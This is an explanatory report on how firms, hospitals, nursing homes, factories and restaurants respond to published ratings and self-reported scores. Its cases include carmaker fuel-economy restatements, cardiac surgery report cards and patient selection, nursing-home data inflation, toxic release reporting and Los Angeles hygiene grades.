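In 2025 the EU lowered the share of driving that it assumes plug-in hybrids do on electricity, and it plans to lower it again in 2027. The carmakers' association wants to cancel the 2027 correction, and electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections. Companies that benefited from a lenient measure also resisted a more accurate one when Nutri-Score revised its formula.

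Fully electric cars may be developing a smaller version of the same problem. TNO found that the Dutch electric fleet used more energy on the road each year, largely because the cars were getting heavier, while its official consumption fell slightly.

### When Hyundai and Kia had to lower their ratings

In November 2012 Hyundai and Kia admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of many cars they sold in the United States, including the Hyundai Elantra and Kia Rio. They overstated it by one to six miles per gallon for models from 2011 to 2013, according to *Consumer Myopia* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2024), a newsletter on economics research. The error affected about 1.6 million vehicles, and Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem call the correction by far the largest restatement in history in *Online Appendix to Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*.

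The companies blamed a procedural error and compensated existing owners. The US government alleged that, among other things, they had picked favourable test results instead of averaging all of them. In 2014 the companies agreed to pay a $100 million penalty to settle the case.

The episode was useful to economists because the ratings changed overnight without any change to the cars. Gillingham and co-authors had records of every new vehicle sale in the United States from August 2011 to June 2014. They estimated that the prices of the affected models fell by 1.2%, or just under $300, according to NBER's *Car Buyers Seem to Undervalue Fuel Economy*.

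*Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2019) estimated that buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents to avoid $1 of future fuel costs. Suppose a car's rating drops from 30 to 28 miles per gallon. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 29 more gallons a year, which cost $100 at $3.50 a gallon. Over 12 years, with future costs discounted at 4% a year, that comes to about $940, but by this estimate the buyer would want only $150 to $370 off the price.

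The news coverage could also have lowered prices by making the companies look dishonest. In that case, buyers cared even less about the fuel itself. But some buyers may never have relied on the old ratings, perhaps because they had read reviews by people who measured their own fuel use. Those buyers would have learned little from the new label.

### Do buyers use the information?

Giving buyers more information does not seem to help much either. In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, Allcott and Knittel (2019) gave new-car shoppers information about fuel economy in two experiments, one at Ford dealerships and one online. The information had no effect on the average fuel economy of the cars the shoppers bought.

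Allcott and Knittel conclude that US fuel economy standards were much stricter than poor information and inattention of this kind could justify. The conclusion suits carmakers, and the working paper acknowledges funding from the Ford-MIT Alliance. The result is still plausible, since it fits the small price change after the Hyundai and Kia restatement. It does not bear on other reasons for having standards, such as cutting carbon emissions.

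Neither experiment tested the label itself, because American shoppers already had it. If most people who care about fuel costs had already read the label, extra information would have little effect on shoppers' choices, even if the label had affected them a lot.

A weak response from buyers can still matter to a carmaker. A company that sells 500,000 affected cars a year and has to take $300 off each one loses $150 million, far more than it would cost to have a few engineers find the last tenth of a mile per gallon. This helps explain why ratings cluster at the label's rounding points. But $300 is small next to the $1,000 step in the Gas Guzzler Tax or the average fine of €1,250 that European makers faced. The comparison is rough because the amounts relate to different changes in fuel economy. Still, it fits the European evidence, in which the gap widened only once taxes and fines depended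 on the figure.

### Crash ratings

The price sticker on a new car in the United States must also show the government's five-star ratings for front crashes, side crashes and rollovers, or say that the government has not rated the model. It does not have to include ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. Makers tend to advertise the institute's ratings when they are good, but they cannot stop the institute from publishing bad ones.

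The institute usually buys its cars from dealers and crashes them itself, so a maker cannot prepare a special car for the test. But makers know exactly which crashes the institute will stage. In 2012 it added a crash in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, much as if the car had clipped a tree. Only three of the first 11 cars tested got one of the top two ratings. Makers then strengthened many of their cars, and more models scored well.

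In 2016 the institute repeated the crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating for protecting the driver. Only one would have earned the top rating on the passenger side, and the Toyota RAV4 would have earned the lowest. Some makers had reinforced only the driver's side, which the institute rated. A few cars looked the same on both sides but still protected the passenger less well than the driver.

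These cars did protect drivers better than before. Starting with the driver's side made sense because every trip has a driver and many have no front passenger. The institute had encouraged makers to fix that side first if doing so let them improve more models quickly. But a buyer who took the rating as a guide to the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger seat. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated got the top score.

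## Did hospital report cards improve care or change which patients were treated?

Hospital report cards both improved care and changed which patients were treated, and researchers still disagree about which effect mattered more. Unlike carmakers, who cannot choose who drives their cars, surgeons can lower their published death rates by declining to operate on patients who are likely to die. Those patients may miss out on operations that would have helped them.

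### What New York and Pennsylvania published

Both states reported deaths after coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a blood vessel around a blocked artery to restore the heart's blood supply. Most bypass operations are planned, so doctors usually have time to decide who should have one.

New York's health department started collecting data on every bypass patient in 1989, after administrative records showed large differences in results (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 2026). The department published death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and for individual surgeons about a year later. Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

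Surgeons do so few operations that luck strongly affects their death rates. A surgeon who does 100 bypasses a year on patients with a 3% risk of dying should expect three deaths, but by chance alone will have six or more about one year in 12. The states therefore left out surgeons with few operations. New York's report on 1994 named only those who had done more than 200 bypasses in three years, according to Cost Management for Cardiac Care's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (1997). *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* describes later Pennsylvania report cards that required only 30 and classed each surgeon as having more deaths than expected, as many as expected, or fewer.

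### How risk adjustment works

The expected number of deaths depends on how sick the patients were. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) explain New York's method in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*. Hospitals record whether each patient has any of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure or a previous heart attack. A statistical model then uses the records of all the state's bypass patients to estimate each person's probability of dying in hospital. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of deaths that an average surgeon would have had with the same patients. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the final step:

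adjusted death rate = (actual death rate ÷ expected death rate) × statewide death rate

Suppose the statewide rate is 3% and two surgeons each operate on 200 people.

| | Deaths | Expected deaths | Actual rate | Expected rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 8 | 10 | 4% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Surgeon B | 5 | 4 | 2.5% | 2% | 3.75% |

Surgeon A lost more patients but gets the better score, because those patients were much sicker.

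The risk adjustment depends on records that hospitals supply themselves, much as American nursing homes do for part of their federal ratings. If surgeon B's hospital starts recording mild lung disease in 40 patients, and the model adds three percentage points to each patient's risk of death, expected deaths rise from 4 to 5.2. Surgeon B's adjusted death rate then falls from 3.75% to 2.9%, even though the patients and the five deaths are the same.

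Surgeons can also exploit what the model leaves out. The model may give two diabetic patients the same 5% risk, but a surgeon who examines them can see that one is frail and the other is not. Turning away the frail one improves the surgeon's score. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) argues that even surgeons without this knowledge have reasons to avoid sick patients. Weak surgeons do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so treating mostly healthy patients makes weak surgeons harder to identify. Surgeons may also fear the publicity after a few unlucky deaths more than they value an equally lucky year.

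### New York's falling death rate

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) was the most influential early evidence in favour of the report cards. It covered all 57,187 people who had bypass surgery without another heart operation in the state's 30 bypass hospitals from 1989 to 1992. The adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a 41% drop. Leivaditis and colleagues note that hospitals and surgeons with good, middling and poor results all improved.

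The actual death rate fell by much less, from 3.52% to 2.78%, or 21%. The rest of the improvement came from a rise in the expected death rate, from 2.62% to 3.54%. The 41% figure is fairer if surgeons were treating sicker patients, but 21% is closer to the truth if hospitals were only recording more risk factors. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that hospitals reported several risk factors much more often once the programme was under way, so better or more generous recording probably explains part of the rise.

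Insurance records can be used to check this without relying on what surgeons reported. Dranove and colleagues measured how much hospital care elderly patients had needed in the year before their operation. In New York and Pennsylvania together, bypass patients in 1994 had needed about 7% less than those in 1990, so the later patients do not seem to have been sicker. The comparison is imperfect because it covers a slightly different period and only people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans.

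Massachusetts later adopted a safeguard against records that exaggerate patients' risk. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes how the state's data centre reviews the case of every patient with a bad outcome and a sample of the rest. The sample matters because exaggerating a risk factor helps a surgeon's score just as much when the patient survives.

Critics also said that New York surgeons were sending their riskiest patients to other states. Omoigui and co-authors (1996) studied bypass patients at the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital in Ohio, and concluded that more high-risk patients were leaving New York after the report cards began. But Peterson and co-authors (1998), whose work California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* summarises, used national Medicare records and found that the share of New Yorkers having their bypass out of state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%.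 Both could be right, since a small group of very sick patients could have left even as the overall share fell. Peterson's figures rule out a large general increase in elderly patients leaving the state.

Death rates were also falling in places without report cards, as surgery improved generally. Peterson and co-authors found that deaths after bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationwide, so a good part of New York's improvement would probably have happened anyway. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) compared New York with Massachusetts, which had no public reporting at the time. The declines in the two states from 1990 to 1992 were not significantly different. But a comparison with one smaller state could easily miss a moderate effect.

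Evidence from other places is just as mixed. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study of Cleveland, where a local programme published hospital death rates. Deaths there fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio. But Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (2003) found that regions with public reporting or an organised improvement programme had lower adjusted death rates among Medicare patients. Between 1994 and 1999, the adjusted rate fell significantly in New Jersey, the only region to start a programme in those years, and stayed about the same elsewhere. The timing suggests the programme may have helped, but this is a single case, and the study grouped public reporting with improvement programmes that need not publish anything.

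### Counting the patients who never had surgery

All of these death rates include only people who had the operation, so they leave out anyone a surgeon turned away. If surgeons operate on fewer very sick patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while the death rate among everyone with heart disease rises.

Dranove and colleagues avoided this by following people who had a heart attack. Because a heart attack is an emergency, patients nearly always go to a hospital whatever surgeons think of their chances, so report cards should not change who is in the group. The group is also relevant to bypass surgery, since 16% of elderly heart attack patients in 1994 had a bypass within a year. The study used Medicare claims from 1987 to 1994, covering 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients across the United States. It compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania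 with the change in other states, the method that Bauner and Rahman used for Nutri-Score, and treated the report cards as taking effect in New York in 1991 and in Pennsylvania in 1993. The researchers also tried 1993 for both states, because New York's report cards did not name surgeons at first, and repeated the main analysis with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey as the comparison states.

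The measure of how sick patients were is the cost of each person's hospital care in the year before admission. The table shows how the average cost changed between 1990 and 1994.

| Change in earlier hospital costs | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

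The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way in all states, as the method requires. Bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards and hardly changed elsewhere. After adjusting for hospital characteristics, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by about 4% to 5%. This is strong evidence of patient selection, although the study measured health by earlier hospital costs, which are a crude guide because about 70% of heart attack patients had none.

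The report cards also made sicker heart attack patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, where average patient severity rose by about 13% relative to other states. Dranove and colleagues call this matching, and it benefits patients if teaching hospitals are better at treating difficult cases. They had no direct measure of hospital quality, so they could not confirm that the patients were going to better hospitals.

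The next table shows the estimated effects on heart attack patients over the following year. Sicker patients are the 29% who had been in hospital in the year before the heart attack.

| Effect of the report cards | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | +0.81 points | +0.16 points |
| Had angioplasty | −1.73 points | −1.50 points |
| Readmitted with heart failure | −0.20 points | +2.07 points |
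| Readmitted with another heart attack | −0.15 points | +0.40 points |
| Died | +0.37 points | +0.35 points |
| Hospital spending | about +3% | about +6% |

Bypass surgery increased among healthier patients, who gained little from it. Sicker patients did not have more bypasses and had fewer angioplasties, an alternative in which a doctor opens the blocked artery with a small balloon. Far more of them returned to hospital with heart failure, which affected about 9% of all heart attack patients each year. Treatment also became slower. The share of patients who had a diagnostic catheter test within a day of admission fell by 3.75 percentage points.

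The effect on deaths is much less certain. The estimates in the table are not statistically significant. But when the researchers assumed that both states' report cards took effect in 1993, the death rate among sicker patients rose by a statistically significant 0.82 percentage points. About a third of patients died within a year. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

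Repeating the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, made the report cards appear to save lives. Deaths within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point. The same data can therefore suggest that report cards helped or that they did not, depending on whether the analysis includes people who did not have surgery.

The evidence that hospitals selected patients is more convincing than the estimated size of the harm. For every 100 sicker patients, the main estimates imply 1.3 fewer procedures but about 2.5 more readmissions. If lost procedures alone explained the increase, each would have to cause nearly two readmissions, even though some patients would have done well without one. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals also became more cautious in ways the data do not show, and that delays caused further harm. When they compared the report-card states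 only with neighbouring states, they found about three fewer procedures and two more readmissions, which are easier to reconcile, and the rise in spending was no longer significant.

Only two states had these report cards, so any other change in their heart care during the same period could be mistaken for an effect of the report cards. The results for heart failure remained after adding separate time trends for the two states. The data also cover only four years at most after publication in New York and two in Pennsylvania. Dranove and colleagues noted that the long-run effects could be better, as some surgeons stop doing bypasses and others improve their skills.

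### Did patients use the report cards?

Few patients used the report cards to choose a surgeon or hospital. Schneider and Epstein surveyed 474 Pennsylvania bypass patients for a study published in 1998. Only 12% knew about the report card before their surgery, and fewer than 1% both knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had much influence on their choice. *How many patients really use quality report cards* quotes their conclusion that publication had "virtually no direct impact" on patients' choices.

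Patients often rely on a cardiologist to recommend a surgeon, so report cards could have worked by changing those recommendations. But *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) reports that a 1996 survey of New York cardiologists found little effect on them. The information was also old when it came out, since New York didn't release its 1999 results until September 2002.

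Cutler and colleagues studied New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999 and found that a hospital flagged for high mortality lost about five bypass patients a month in the following year, or roughly 10% of its volume. Hospitals flagged for low mortality gained none. Nearly all the lost patients were relatively healthy, perhaps because they had more time to look for another hospital. Surgeons at hospitals flagged for high mortality may also have chosen to do fewer routine operations, or left.

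Other studies differ on how much patients switched. Jha and Epstein (2006) found that report cards had no effect on hospitals' market shares in New York between 1989 and 2002, according to the medical news site MDedge. AHRQ's *Publishing report cards about a surgeon's quality influences consumer selection of surgeons* describes a study of New York Medicare patients in which the published results did affect which surgeon people used. Both findings can be true because a patient can change surgeon without changing hospital. This evidence suggests that few patients switched, and that any large improvement must have come from hospitals and surgeons.

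### Why surgeons responded anyway

Cutler and colleagues found that flagged hospitals' adjusted death rates fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year, from an average of 3.82% before the flag, and stayed lower for about three years. Part of this drop may be luck, since a hospital flagged after an unusually bad spell will tend to do better next time even if nothing changes. The number of high-risk patients at flagged hospitals did not fall, which counts against patient selection as the explanation. However, the researchers judged risk by what hospitals had recorded, and they compared hospitals within New York, so they would have missed a change if all surgeons in the state had become more cautious at once.

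Hospitals that are losing business have a financial reason to improve, since heart surgery is very profitable. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad 2013) uses Pennsylvania's report cards to test whether surgeons also improve for other reasons. Surgeons already knew how many of their own patients died, but until the report cards were published they had little idea how their death rates compared with those of surgeons across the state who treated similar patients.

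Kolstad estimated how strongly patients would react to each surgeon's results, and therefore how much income depended on them. This let him separate surgeons' response to profit from their response to new information about their own standing that was unrelated to patient demand. The response to the new information was four times as large as the response to profit.

The finding helps explain how a report card that hardly any patients read can still change surgery. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman speculated that guilt or embarrassment moves the people being measured, and Kolstad estimated the size of a similar motive. His result depends on a model of what surgeons already knew and on risk adjustment that can distinguish better surgeons from those with easier patients. It also comes from a profession with strong norms about helping patients, so the four-to-one ratio may not apply to a cereal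 maker.

If surgeons care about their standing, sending them their results in private might work as well as publishing them and would give them less reason to avoid sick patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) discusses evidence against this. Chen and Meinecke found, as Dranove and colleagues did, that both quality improvement and patient selection appeared when the results were public. But hospitals in northern New England shared results among themselves, visited each other's operating theatres and reported a large fall in deaths without publishing any surgeon's figures. Ghali and colleagues' comparison makes it harder to credit that fall to the hospitals' cooperation, because death rates were also falling in Massachusetts, which had neither public report cards nor a similar programme.

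Jha and Epstein found that surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to retire or stop practising in the state. Their departures could improve care considerably if the ratings identified poor surgeons, but some good surgeons who had been unlucky or had taken on difficult patients would also leave.

### What the wider evidence adds

Published results also cover services other than bypass surgery. Cochrane's *Impact of public release of performance data* (2018), a systematic review across health care, found 12 trials and other controlled studies that met its standards. Together they covered more than 7,500 providers in the United States, Canada, South Korea, China and the Netherlands.

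| Question | Studies | What the review concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Do patients choose different care? | 3 | Perhaps little or no difference |
| Do providers make different decisions? | 4 | Perhaps little or no difference |
| Does provider performance improve? | 1 | Perhaps little or no difference |
| Do patients' outcomes improve? | 5 | Perhaps slightly |

The reviewers rated all of this evidence as low in certainty. The studies covered different illnesses and methods of publication, and some found changes where others found none. One study suggested that disadvantaged people may respond less. The 12 studies provided no evidence about harms, the main worry about report cards, so harms can't be ruled out. The estimate for provider performance comes from 82 providers in one study, too few to draw strong conclusions about surgeons.

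### Avoiding the riskiest artery procedures

Surgeons have said that report cards influence whom they treat. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons reported that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass, and 59% of cardiologists reported more difficulty finding surgeons for severely ill patients. In another survey, described by Leivaditis and colleagues, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to do a high-risk bypass, which the state reported, than to repair a torn aorta at the same risk, which the state did not report. Survey answers may not match what surgeons do, but most of these surgeons admitted to something that reflects badly on them.

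Some states later published results for angioplasty as well, which raised the same concern. Joynt and co-authors (2012) compared Medicare patients after a heart attack in New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts with those in nearby states without public reports. About 38% had an angioplasty in the reporting states and 43% elsewhere, and the gap remained after adjusting for patients' health. Overall death rates were no different. Doctors may have been skipping some procedures that would not have helped, although an average can also hide harm to some patients and benefit to others.

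The concern is greatest for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly fails to pump enough blood. Many of these patients die even with the best treatment, so treating them can lower a doctor's score. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients in shock in states with public reporting were less likely to receive a device that helps the heart pump and more likely to die. Among people whose shock followed a heart attack, device use was also lower, but the difference in deaths was not significant. States differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a before-and-after study with a control group.

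New York responded in 2006 by leaving patients in shock out of its published angioplasty results. Leivaditis and colleagues report that exclusions of this kind have been associated with less avoidance of high-risk patients, though doctors may still undertreat other groups. An exclusion removes the penalty for trying to save someone who will probably die, but the published figures then do not measure how well a hospital treats its sickest patients. Doctors also have some discretion over which patients count as being in shock, so a doctor who expects a patient to die has a reason to record borderline symptoms as shock.

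### Where researchers still disagree

Leivaditis and colleagues, mostly surgeons and other clinicians, conclude that public reporting has brought modest but meaningful improvements, and they want better risk adjustment and less emphasis on blame. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), three cardiologists writing in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, are more cautious about publishing results for individual doctors. They note that reviews find mostly positive effects on outcomes but that the studies vary too much for a firm conclusion. Dranove and colleagues, mostly economists, found net harm, but Cutler and Kolstad, also economists, both found that quality improved, so the dispute does not divide neatly by profession.

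The studies disagree largely because they follow different patients. The favourable ones mostly follow people who had surgery, while the strongest unfavourable one, by Dranove and colleagues, follows people who might have needed it. The second approach is better for judging the overall effect because it includes patients whom surgeons turn away. But that study ends in 1994, and the later work on New York by Cutler and colleagues covers only bypass patients, so neither shows whether the early harm to sicker patients lasted as surgeons became used to report cards and some of the weakest surgeons left.

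Dranove and colleagues proposed changing the report card so that hospitals would report deaths among everyone with an illness, not only those who had a particular operation. A hospital that refused a heart attack patient a bypass would still have to include that patient in its figures. But a heart attack patient's survival depends on the ambulance, the emergency department and the ward as well as the surgeon, so this measure would be much less useful for choosing a surgeon.

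## What happens when firms supply the data for their own scores?

Firms that supply the data for their own scores often report better results than independent records show. Carmakers test many of their own cars, and New York's hospitals recorded the conditions that made their patients count as high-risk. The usual remedy is verification by someone other than the scored firm. Three American schemes used different checks: star ratings for nursing homes, a public register of toxic pollution, and hygiene grades for restaurants. Their record is also relevant to whether outsiders should review AI developers' safety reports.

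### Nursing-home star ratings

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars on a public website. Brookings' *Nursing home ratings* explains that an on-site inspection sets the initial rating. The home then reports its own staffing and quality measures, which can add or remove up to two stars. A home with three stars from the inspectors could therefore reach five based on the data it reported.

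Nursing homes had an incentive to earn more stars. Brookings (2016) cites an estimate by Werner and co-authors that after the ratings came out, the market share of one-star homes fell by 8% and that of five-star homes rose by more than 6%. At the time, Medicare had no auditing system to catch homes that exaggerated.

Niam Yaraghi and co-authors compared the inspections with the self-reported measures for 1,219 California nursing homes from 2009 to 2013, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Some nursing homes inflate self-reporting to boost CMS star rating*. The self-reported scores rose over time, which raised overall ratings. NIHCM, an American health care research foundation, reports that these scores correlated little with inspection results. Homes that stood to gain more money from a better rating were also more likely to raise it through the measures they reported themselves.

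The weak correlation alone is not strong evidence of inflation, because a home could hire more nurses and still fail an inspection over a dirty kitchen. Resident complaints are a better test. Homes with the same inspection rating drew similar numbers of complaints, whatever stars they gained from self-reported data, which suggests that those extra stars were a poor measure of care. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* gives the researchers' estimate that at least 6% of homes inflated their figures.

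### Staffing figures from payroll records

Nursing homes used to report their staffing only for a short period around an inspection (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, 2019). The 2010 Affordable Care Act required them to submit payroll data instead (RTI, *Nursing Home Staffing*). These records cover every day of the year, and Medicare was using them in the ratings by 2018.

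Fangli Geng and co-authors examined a year of payroll records from 15,399 nursing homes. *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, in the trade publication McKnight's, reports that 70% of homes had claimed more direct-care staff under the old system than their payroll records showed. An earlier analysis, also covered by McKnight's, found an average drop of 12% in reported staffing. KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked* reports that a quarter of homes had no registered nurse at work on at least one day in the last three months of 2017.

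Medicare objected that the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently, and an industry representative compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, so some of the gap is not exaggeration. But the difference in periods was also a weakness of the old system, because a home that brought in extra staff around its inspection could report them truthfully and still get a rating that did not reflect its staffing for the rest of the year. The gap was also largest at for-profit homes, followed by non-profits and then government-run homes, an order that a change in counting rules alone would not obviously produce.

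Nursing homes still submit the payroll data themselves, but a home that reports a nurse who doesn't exist now also has to account for her wages, which makes lying harder.

### Falls that homes did not report

Nursing homes assess each resident on a standard federal form, the Minimum Data Set. The answers help determine the resident's care plan, the home's Medicare payments, and the home's quality measures, which include the rate of falls with major injury.

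Prachi Sanghavi, a health researcher at the University of Chicago, checked nursing homes' safety reports against hospital bills. When a resident breaks a hip and goes to the hospital, the hospital bills Medicare whatever the home reports. UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* reports that only 57.5% of the falls in hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 appeared in the homes' own data. For bedsores, *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* gives 59.7%.

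When its developers tested the form, nurses from the homes and research nurses filled it in consistently, so the form itself does not seem to be the problem. But the government checks the finished reports only loosely and rarely penalises errors.

Under-reporting makes honest homes look worse. Suppose two homes each have 200 residents and ten serious falls a year. One reports all ten and shows a rate of 5%, while the other reports six and shows 3%. A family comparing them would choose the second, although the two homes are equally safe. The comparison is the same whether the second home hid the other four falls or forgot to record them.

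*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers falls that put Medicare-enrolled residents in hospital. The unreported share was almost the same as Sanghavi had found in data from a decade earlier. Publicity about the missing falls seems to have done little to improve reporting, whereas staffing figures became more accurate when Medicare changed their source.

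### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release into the air, water and land each year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, and reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2000. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so they can lower their figures by changing how they estimate.

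De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' self-reported emissions with readings from government air monitors. Large falls in reported emissions did not always come with similar falls in measured concentrations. This is good evidence that some of the reported improvement did not happen, but it does not identify which plants were responsible, because the monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and neighbouring factories.

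They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of measurements that span a wide range, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law:

share of numbers starting with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The monitor readings followed the expected pattern, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not.

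This test costs almost nothing because it needs only the reports. But it cannot distinguish a lie from a rough, honest estimate, and it would miss a plant that halved all its true figures, because that leaves the pattern intact.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County sends its own inspectors to score restaurants' hygiene instead of relying on restaurants to report it. The inspectors visit about twice a year, on no fixed schedule. They start from 100 points and deduct points for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature or 3 for signs of cockroaches. After a television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens in November 1997, the county introduced grade cards for restaurant windows. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

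Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90, but more than half of the rise came from changes in how the county counted violations. After allowing for those changes, they estimated that compulsory display of grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and voluntary display by 3.25 points.

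Customers also responded. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The difference between an A and a B was worth about $13,000 a year to the average restaurant.

The scores also developed a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie thought it much more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants were aiming for that number. Higher scores alone therefore could not prove that kitchens were cleaner.

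Two findings are hard to explain by lenient inspection. Violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls, fell by 19%. An inspector cannot easily ignore these, because a colleague would find them at the next visit. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness also fell.

### Did the grades prevent food poisoning?

The estimate of a 20% fall in illness became the main argument for restaurant grades elsewhere, and nearly 30 places adopted grades after it appeared. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that an earlier salmonella outbreak explains the fall better than the grades do.

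The outbreak hit Southern California in the early 1990s, and investigators traced much of it to eggs from one large ranch. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, when the outbreak was already fading, and they compared Los Angeles with all of California, most of which the outbreak had not affected. Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
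|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model estimated an effect of about the same size, although none of those counties had introduced grades that year.

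The model had a second problem. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, to allow for general changes in hospital admissions. The full calculation is

effect = (change in food-borne illness − change in other disorders, in Los Angeles) − (the same difference elsewhere)

Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 19% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California after Los Angeles introduced the grades. Admissions for other disorders rose by about 8% in Los Angeles and 9% elsewhere. Relative to those other admissions, food-borne admissions fell by 27 points in Los Angeles and 28 elsewhere, so the grades had almost no effect. Jin and Leslie instead assumed in their model that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. This sets the 28-point drop there to zero and attributes nearly all of the 27-point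 drop in Los Angeles to the grades.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal, accepting that results without this assumption were more trustworthy and that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California. But the fall in Los Angeles was larger than in central and northern California, and they suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

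Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt this. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline began after the 1994 peak, long before the grades. If the benefits had spread from Los Angeles, they should have appeared there first and reached other counties gradually. Instead, the estimated effect is equally large across the region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants.

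The evidence therefore does not show that the grades prevented illness, although they could have had a small effect. Los Angeles hospitals admitted only about 213 salmonella patients a year, too few to reveal a modest change. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so those findings still stand.

### When inspectors inflate the grade

Outside inspectors have no stake in a restaurant's profits, but they have to deal with its owner in person. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) found that 703 San Diego restaurants had scored exactly 90 at their latest inspection, while only two had scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. Restaurants could pay for another inspection, but too few did to explain the gap. In 1980, a San Diego inspector told a newspaper that at 89 points, "I usually warn somebody."

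A rule change in Las Vegas made it possible to estimate how many violations restaurant inspectors were leaving out. Serious violations counted for 3 or 5 points each against a restaurant, minor ones counted for 1, and a restaurant with more than 10 points lost its A. A restaurant with two 5-point violations would therefore drop to a B if the inspector recorded one minor violation. In 2013 the health district stopped counting minor violations towards the grade, but inspectors still had to record them.

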